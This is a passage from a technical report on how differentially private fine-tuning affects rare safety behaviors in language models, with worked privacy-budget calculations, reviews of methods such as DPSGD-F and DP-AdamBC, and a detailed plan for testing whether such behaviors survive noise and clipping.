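Harmless data has a less predictable effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and checked their safety after each of five passes. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Private runs often stop early because every update uses some of the privacy budget, so they may stop when harmful answers are most common. However, these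 experiments used no noise. In the earlier test with Mixtral, noise reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it.

If safety training comes last, the rare examples keep their full gradients and no later private stage weakens their effect. The guarantee for the private data still holds if the safety stage doesn't reuse that data. Developers may write new examples to fix failures they find in the privately trained model, because the guarantee also covers anything derived from that model. Choosing topics by reading the private conversations would break the guarantee.

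Training on safety last could overwrite some of what the private stage taught, and customers who fine-tune the model later can still erode the safety behavior. If noise was added during pretraining, the model may also lack concepts that the safety examples depend on. No published experiment seems to have compared teaching a rare safety behavior before the private stage with teaching it after. The cautious choice is to teach safety before the private stage and repeat the rare cases afterward.

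A developer can also mix alignment examples into the fine-tuning data, which *GradShield* lists among the known defenses. In a private run, adding them to the private dataset would expose them to clipping and noise. But if the examples are public, the developer can compute their average gradient separately and add it to each update after the noise has been applied. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and the developer can give the safety gradient any weight. The method appears to be untested on safety behavior.

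The main method in *GradShield* removes fine-tuning examples whose gradients would lower a safety score, and it kept the success rate of attacks below 6 percent. It would need changes for differentially private training because its cutoff depends on the scores of all the examples. One person's record could affect which other records stay, and the calculated ε would no longer be correct. A cutoff fixed in advance would avoid this. The safety score measures refusal by comparing how strongly the model favors "I" over "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, so the filter might keep an example that damages the model's response to an emergency.

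### New examples, copies and extra weight

If the safety data are private, the best remedy is more examples from different people. Each one is a new unit of privacy, so it adds to the combined gradient without increasing any one person's influence. The examples should vary as real emergencies would, such as in the homework subject, the drug and how the student mentions it. Variety makes the gradients somewhat less similar, but a model trained on 200 nearly identical conversations might respond well only to that conversation.

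Copying the existing examples, by contrast, can weaken privacy for the people behind them. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating each rare record k times multiplies those people's ε by k. This applies when DP-SGD clips each copy separately. If the developer instead clips all of one person's copies together, ε stays the same, but the copies don't raise the limit on how much that person's data can change a training update.

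Blending examples can weaken the privacy guarantee even more than copying them. SMOTE, a common technique, creates new records by averaging a rare record with one of its nearest neighbors, so one person's data can end up in many new records. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that SMOTE raises an ε of 1 to 213 for data with 25 features. If a language model writes ten paraphrases of one person's conversation, all ten depend on that person's data, so they have to be counted like copies when calculating the guarantee. Copying or paraphrasing invented examples doesn't weaken anyone's privacy.

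The effect of giving rare examples more weight depends on where the weight is applied. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that multiplying an example's loss by ten before clipping leaves ε unchanged, because clipping still limits the gradient's length to C. For the same reason, the extra weight adds nothing to a gradient that was already longer than C, and rare examples tend to have long gradients. If the weights depend on private counts, the developer must account for that separately.

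Multiplying the gradient by ten after clipping increases its effect on the model, but it raises the limit on that person's contribution to 10C, so the noise has to grow tenfold to keep the same ε. Xu and colleagues tried this kind of weighting on the handwritten digits, giving smaller groups more weight. Accuracy on the rare 8s fell by 15 points instead of 68, but accuracy on the common 2s fell by 15 instead of 7.

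Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on eight small datasets with a rare class. A neural network trained with DP-SGD and a weighted loss ranked last on seven of eight measures. They did not test the same DP-SGD network without the weights, so the result doesn't show whether the weights helped or hurt. The method that ranked first on seven measures trains a private generator, uses it to produce equal numbers of common and rare records, and then trains an ordinary model on those records. Once the generator has been trained privately, it can produce any number of records without further privacy loss.

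That generator worked only on data with few features. For text, Chen and colleagues point to research that fine-tunes a language model with noise and has it write new examples. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to preference data. But noise can keep the generator from learning a rare safety behavior, just as it can with the final model. If the generator doesn't learn how to respond to the student with the pills, it will write plausible conversations with the wrong response. Training on thousands of these would make the final model's responses worse, so someone would have to check the generated examples first.

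### A category with 20 examples

Suppose a developer has 20,000 private conversations, 20 of which teach the response to the student with the pills. The plan is to use batches of 200, 500 updates (five passes) and σ = 1. Each conversation has a 1 percent chance of entering a batch. With an agreement of ρ = 0.3, the estimated ratio of push to noise is

20 · 0.01 · 0.3 · √500 / 1 ≈ 1.3.

The table shows what happens if the developer changes the plan. The ε values are estimates for δ = 10⁻⁵.

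| Plan | Batch | Updates | σ | Ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples | 200 | 500 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 200 independent examples | 200 | 500 | 1 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 20 examples, each appearing ten times | 200 | 500 | 1 | 13 | 1.3 for most people, at least 13 for these 20 |
| Fourfold batch, same number of updates | 800 | 500 | 1 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Fourfold batch, same number of passes | 800 | 125 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
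| Fourfold batch, σ raised to keep ε | 800 | 500 | 2.75 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

In the second and third rows, the 180 additional records replace ordinary conversations, so the dataset stays the same size. The first row can be checked against *DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026), which reports an ε of 1.11 for σ = 1.1 with nearly the same sampling rate and number of updates.

The independent examples raise the ratio tenfold and leave ε unchanged. With the same number of updates, the larger batch raises the ratio fourfold but raises ε more than fourfold. If the developer adds enough noise to bring ε back to 1.3, the ratio falls to about 1.5 times its original value.

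A rough rule from Berrada and colleagues explains why: ε ≈ B√T/(σN), for batch size B and dataset size N. The rule leaves out δ, so it is useful only to show how the quantities change together. Since q = B/N, the ratio is roughly proportional to n · ρ · ε. For a fixed ε, a developer therefore can't gain much by trading batch size, updates and noise against one another. The main exception is a plan with a very small σ, where the true ε is much higher than this estimate. A larger batch with more noise then improves the ratio, as it did modestly here. Otherwise, the developer needs more examples, better agreement or a weaker guarantee to improve the ratio.

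Even 200 examples may be too few. GPT-2 began to learn invented facts at a ratio of around 100, and reaching that ratio in this plan would take about 1,500 independent examples. A capable model that already knows part of the response might need far fewer.

### Starting from a capable model

Berrada and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence that pretraining helps. They pretrained image models without noise, then fine-tuned them with DP-SGD. On ImageNet, their best model was 88.5 percent accurate at ε = 8, only 1.4 points below the same model fine-tuned without privacy. They credit four changes, in order of importance: a network that works well without batch normalization (a common component that DP-SGD can't use), much larger batches, careful tuning of σ, and averaging the parameters over training.

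They also fine-tuned models to find diseases in chest X-rays and compared the results by patients' age, sex and race. The gaps between groups were similar in the private and ordinary models. Results varied more for small groups, but the average difference between private and ordinary models stayed close to zero.

This is encouraging for a behavior that needs the same skill in a less common setting. Pneumonia looks broadly similar in patients of different ages, so examples from one age group help the model with another. But the student with the pills needs a different response from the one ordinary homework conversations teach, so those conversations help less. Berrada and colleagues say that a group may need some minimum size before a private model treats it as well as an ordinary model does, and they recommend that developers check their own application.

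### Retuning on the private model

Developers often choose settings in ordinary training and reuse them when they add noise. Earlier research had suggested that reusing them causes most of the unequal loss, and that tuning the private model directly would largely remove it. Demelius and colleagues tested this on their six datasets. On the smaller ones, they tried 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes, activation function, optimizer and clipping bound for private training.

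Retuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on two of the four datasets where DP-SGD had widened it, but closed the gap on only one. It did not significantly narrow the gap on the handwritten digits with most of the 8s removed, the dataset closest to the case of a rare safety behavior. Tuning only the clipping bound gave no consistent benefit.

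Retuning is still worth doing because settings copied from ordinary training sometimes worked well and sometimes failed badly, while the best private settings gave steadier results. Demelius and colleagues also found that private settings with similar high accuracy had similar gaps, and therefore expect little further gain from tuning for accuracy and fairness together. That may not hold for a rare safety behavior, which can disappear without changing average accuracy much, so a developer should include that behavior in the score used to choose the settings.

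Each trial run uses the private data, so choosing the best run leaks a little more than the ε of that run alone. Methods for private tuning exist but are immature. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that the extra leak is usually small in practice, but a developer who reports a formal guarantee has to include it. Developers can reduce the extra leak by tuning on public conversations that resemble the private ones, then training once on the private data.

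The version of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor is also worth trying. It rarely did harm. With tuned settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap on the digits and on photos of faces, but not on the other four datasets.

### A separate clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues designed a method called DPSGD-F that clips less severely in groups with many long gradients. The developer has to label every example with its group and choose a base clipping bound C₀. Each update then runs as follows:

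1. Draw a batch and compute each example's gradient.
2. In each group k, count the gradients longer than C₀ and the gradients no longer than C₀.
3. Add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to every count. From the noisy counts, estimate the share of long gradients in the group, sₖ, and in the whole batch, s.
4. Set the group's clipping bound to Cₖ = C₀ · (1 + sₖ/s).
5. Clip each gradient to its group's bound and add up the results.
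6. Add noise with standard deviation σ₂ times the largest Cₖ, divide by the batch size and update the model.

Suppose 30 percent of all gradients in a batch are longer than C₀, compared with 90 percent in a rare group and 15 percent in a common one. The rare group's bound is then 4C₀ and the common group's is 1.5C₀. A rare example's clipped gradient can be four times as long as with a bound of C₀, but the noise is also four times as large, so its maximum length relative to the noise is the same as in ordinary DP-SGD. The benefit is that the maximum for common examples is now less than half the maximum for rare ones. This could help most with safety behaviors that are exceptions to a common rule.

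Xu and colleagues set σ₁ to ten times σ₂, so the counts used only about 0.01 of the total privacy budget (ε) of 6.55 in the digit experiment. They made 19 fewer updates, out of about 12,800, to keep ε the same as for DP-SGD. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 (500 examples) | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
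| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| DPSGD-F, C₀ = 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Much of the improvement over the first row probably comes from larger steps, because a larger clipping bound lengthens every step at the same learning rate. The largest group bound in DPSGD-F was close to 3, so DP-SGD with C = 3 is the fairer comparison. Even in that comparison, DPSGD-F reduced the loss on the 8s from 20 points to 4. It also helped on the two census datasets, where weights based on group size mostly failed. In the Dutch data, the loss for men fell from 15.3 points to 1.6.

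The method is hard to use for very rare groups. In the digit experiment, the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, while a batch held only two or three images of the digit 8, so many estimates must have been far off. In the plan with 20 examples, only about one batch in five would contain any of them. A developer could instead fix the rare group's bound in advance, which causes no extra privacy loss if the choice doesn't depend on private data. Either way, the method helps only categories that someone has labeled. Xu and colleagues tested it on digits and census records, but apparently no one has tested it on a language model's safety behavior.

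### Noise and the Adam optimizer

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so it changes a parameter with a small, steady gradient about as much as one with a large, steady gradient.

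Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, show that noise interferes with Adam's step scaling because it averages out of the running average of the gradient but adds (σC/B)² to the running average of the squared gradient. If a parameter's steady gradient is three times as large as the noise in the average, σC/B, its step is about 95 percent of the normal size. If the gradient is a tenth as large as the noise, the step is only about 10 percent. A rare behavior probably depends on many of these faint gradients. In typical private runs, the noise term dominates, and Adam behaves much like DP-SGD with momentum.

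Their correction subtracts (σC/B)² before taking the square root. It uses only σ, C and B, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and it raised accuracy by up to 3.5 points on image, text and graph tasks. But Tasnim and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in all their comparisons with uncorrected private Adam. Accuracy fell from 91.7 to 84.0 percent on handwritten digits at σ = 1, and from 52.0 to 48.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.1. They trained for only five passes and used the same learning rate for both versions, so retuning might have changed the result.

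The correction enlarges the signal and the noise in a parameter's update by the same factor, so it can't recover a signal that the noise has hidden. It could still help where a faint signal is steady enough to build up over many updates. Neither paper reports accuracy for rare groups or tests safety behavior, so a developer who tries the correction should compare models trained with and without it on the rare cases.

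## Testing whether rare safety behavior survived

A developer can test what noise does to a rare safety behavior by adapting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment. The developer would train four versions of a language model: one with neither clipping nor noise, one with clipping only, one with noise only, and one with both. Nobody appears to have published this test for safety behavior, but most of the methods it needs are available from other research.

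### Training the four versions

All four versions start from the same model and use the same data, batch size, learning rate and number of updates. The noise-only version gets noise of the same size (σC) as the version with both clipping and noise, although its gradients are not clipped. The three versions without both have no privacy guarantee, so the developer should use public or invented conversations that resemble the private ones.

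The dataset includes several rare safety categories, each with a known number of examples. Under the earlier plan for 20,000 conversations, categories with 20, 100, 500 and 1,500 examples would have push-to-noise ratios of about 1.3, 6.7, 34 and 100, respectively. Noise could easily erase a behavior at the lowest of these ratios, and the highest is the ratio at which GPT-2 began to learn invented facts.

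At least one category should have no examples, to show what the model can do without them. The version trained without clipping or noise also has to improve when it gets examples. Otherwise there is no learned behavior for noise to erase, which was the problem with Bhujel's test of a medical chatbot.

Some categories are harder to learn than others, which could look like an effect of rarity. Changing which categories are rare from run to run solves this. The case of the student with the pills might get 20 training examples in one run and 500 in the next, while a different emergency gets 500 and then 20.

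With four versions, the developer can also calculate how much of the loss comes from combining clipping and noise. In the digit experiment, each alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, and both together lowered it by 20. Their separate effects add up to 8 points, so the other 12 come from the combination.

### Equal training and equal ability

A private model that handles an emergency badly may just be weaker overall. To check this, the developer can save copies of the ordinary model during training and pick the one whose general test scores match the private model's. If that copy responds well to the student with the pills and the private model doesn't, general weakness is an unlikely explanation. If both fail, the private model may only be learning everything more slowly.

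Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Reddit models show that such a comparison is possible. The ordinary model predicted 18.3 percent of next words correctly after 1,000 rounds of training, and the private models reached just over 18 percent after 2,000 or 3,000. Lower overall accuracy therefore can't explain the private models' smaller vocabulary. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with GPT-2 to rule out the same explanation, but a saved copy from the same run is a better match because it shares the private model's training data.

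The developer should also repeat the comparison with settings tuned separately for each version, since Demelius and colleagues found that copied settings were unreliable. The final test must not include any prompts used for tuning.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Each safety category needs its own score. If a category makes up 1 percent of a test and its score falls from 97 to 77 percent, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar result for a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the model's score for declining unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points, but the average over seven kinds of behavior did not change.

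The number of prompts depends on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate p measured on n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). Kaplan notes that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Together these give the number of prompts per model needed to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂:

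n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| What the developer wants to detect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| A fall from 97% to 77% | About 40 |
| A fall from 97% to 90% | About 190 |
| A fall from 97% to 95% | About 1,500 |
| The extra 12 points from combining clipping and noise | About 180 |

The formula is approximate for the smallest of these samples. Giving every version the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If the two models' results are correlated at 0.3, about 140 prompts are enough to detect the fall from 97 to 90 percent.

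To show that failures are rare, the developer needs an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass 300 independent trials in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the model passes all 300, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. One failure in 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6 percent.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, and 300 rewordings of one conversation are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage, so the same precision would take nine times as many questions. Kaplan wrote 30 separate questions with six wordings each and treated the sample size as 30. The smallest detectable shift was about 3 points in a model that behaved well 95 percent of the time, and about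 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. With a set of 35 standard harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

The developer should also test the same model twice. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan tested each of 40 model setups twice on questions about power and resources and found a significant difference in two of them, about as many as chance would produce. A developer who tests 40 safety categories should expect about two false alarms.

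More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. With 190 prompts, a developer can show that one trained model is worse than another, but the cause might be luck in a single run. Suppose a category's score has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With one run per version, the difference between two versions then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Five runs per version reduce that to about 3 points, so the test would still reliably detect only falls of at least about 9 points. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* used ten harmful prompts and one run per method, and even a gap between 50 and 20 percent refusals was not statistically significant.

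Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the behavior survived, so Kaplan also reports how large a shift the test could have missed. If the ordinary model scores 97 percent and the private one 96 percent on 190 prompts each, the private model could still be about 4 points worse.

### Failures that one reply can miss

A model may respond well to a prompt once and badly the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it replied once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it replied 10,000 times to each.

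Sampling that many replies is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model to make harmful replies more common, sample k replies from it, and correct for the steering:

estimated risk = (1/k) · sum of h · p/q over the k replies.

Here p is the probability of a reply under the original model, q is its probability under the steered copy, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful and each is a thousand times more likely under the steered copy. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has. Angell and colleagues tested it on harmful answers, flattery and false statements. A developer would need to check that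 it also works for failures to act, such as ignoring the student's message.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to sample more replies only where failures seem likely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) chooses which prompts to try again based on first-round results and similarities between prompts.

The wording of a question can also change how often a model answers safely. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in 5,000 attempts. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Qwen, the estimate rose to 45 percent. A test based on the student with the pills should therefore vary how the student mentions them.

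In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a small set of prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set. They estimate each prompt's failure probability p and fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails 0.1 percent of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 percent of the time. This lowers −ln p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Lowering it by a third twice more gives a failure probability of about 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

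The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. If the test prompts are all homework conversations with no emergencies, they can't be used to forecast how the model would respond to one.

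The model's settings can also hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice that was 75 percent harmful. When both models reasoned first, it scored about 1 point lower than a model trained on correct advice at declining power and resources it didn't need. The gap was 30 points with reasoning switched off. Noise may not act the same way, but developers should test every setting that users will have.

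### Refusing, helping and failing to understand

A model that refuses everything would score well if it were tested only on harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) therefore measures both how often attacks succeed on harmful prompts and how often the model refuses harmless ones. For rare safety behaviors, the harmless prompts should closely resemble the harmful ones. For example, requests for help with poisoning someone should be paired with questions from parents whose child has swallowed a household poison.

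Models also sometimes give safe answers without refusing, which is why Vishnubhotla and colleagues found more compliance than harm when they scored the same replies for both. In the smallest model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. Counting keywords is even less reliable. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* acknowledges that its keyword score can rate a well-written refusal as more harmful than a harmful answer.

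A model that can no longer answer coherently can be mistaken for a safe model or a harmful one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, and an automated judge then rated 36 percent of its replies to safety prompts as harmful, up from 7 percent. But Qwen models trained on that task tended to answer everything with a single letter, and the judge counted many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model damaged by noise could produce similar nonsense, so incoherent replies should be labeled separately from safe and harmful ones.

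For the student with the pills, the developer should record separately whether the model identifies the danger, stops the homework and gives correct advice. The developer can then start a new conversation and ask directly what to do after an overdose of the same drug. If the model answers correctly there but continues with the homework in the original conversation, it has the medical knowledge but doesn't use it when it is needed.

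An AI judge can do much of the scoring, but its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. If the model fails 1 percent of the time, the judge will flag about 2.9 percent of its responses, and most of the flagged responses will be good. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this by estimating both error rates on a small set of human-labeled responses.

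Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes mostly cancel out in a comparison of two models, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on both. The mistakes may differ if noise makes one model's replies less coherent. A category with 190 prompts is small enough for people to read every reply.

### Why one kind of test is not enough

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) shows how much the conclusion can depend on the test. The paper compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models on several measures of social bias. Some tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. Others have the model complete a text about a man or a woman, or answer questions.

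| Measure | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences, CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Gap between men and women in how respectful completions are, BOLD | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Gap between men and women in how positive completions are, HolisticBias | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Preference for stereotyped answers about race, BBQ (50 is neutral) | 49.0 | 51.8 | 46.1 |
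| Correct answers about race when the text gives the answer, BBQ (33% is chance) | 32% | 39% | 49% |

VaultGemma showed less bias when it scored sentences, but results were mixed when it completed texts. Its best-looking result, an almost neutral score on the BBQ questions, reflects an inability to answer them. It did no better than chance even when the text gave the answer, and a model that guesses will choose stereotyped and other answers about equally often. Tenorio and colleagues also tested predictions from census, criminal and credit records, but most of these comparisons were uninformative because scores were again close to chance.

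The study has only one private model and no ordinary model that matches it exactly, so it can't show that noise caused the differences. It does show why a developer shouldn't infer that a model will behave safely from the probabilities it gives to prewritten responses. A private model might give a good response to the student a higher probability than a bad one and still write something else.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

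The developer can use the same four versions to test whether noise kept out hazardous knowledge. It can plant harmless invented facts as stand-ins for that knowledge, as Ramesh and colleagues did with GPT-2, at the same frequencies as the safety examples. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer reveals partial learning that a right-or-wrong score would miss.

The test needs several formats, such as multiple choice, open questions, true-or-false statements and passages to complete, because a model that fails in one format may still succeed in another.

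A brief retraining test can then show whether a fact is missing or only hidden. The developer retrains each version on half of the planted facts, then asks about the other half. If the facts are unrelated to one another, right answers about the second half must come from the original training or from guessing. A control model that never saw any of the facts shows how many come from guessing. Repeating the test after retraining on ordinary text is also worthwhile, because such retraining was enough to undo some unlearning in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

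### Interpreting the results

The table assumes that the developer has used enough prompts and runs to rule out chance.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rare behavior is much worse with both clipping and noise than their separate effects would predict | Clipping shortens the examples' gradients and noise then hides them, as with the handwritten 8s |
| Clipping alone causes most of the loss | The examples depend on long gradients, and longer training may restore the behavior |
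| Noise alone causes most of the loss | The noise overwhelms even unclipped gradients or damages skills that the behavior needs |
| Common and rare behaviors fall by similar amounts, along with general ability | The noise has weakened the whole model |
| The private model and an ordinary model of equal general ability fail equally often | The private model may only be learning more slowly, and noise may not single out the rare behavior |
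| The behavior is good in every version, even with no examples | Earlier training already teaches it |
| The behavior is poor in every version, even with many examples | The examples don't teach it, so the test can't show what noise does |
| The model refuses both harmful requests and similar harmless ones | It has kept the general rule and lost the exceptions |
| The model gives correct advice when asked directly, but not during homework | It has the knowledge but hasn't learned when to use it |
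| A planted fact is missing from direct answers but returns after retraining on other facts | The model learned the fact, and the first test failed to reveal it |
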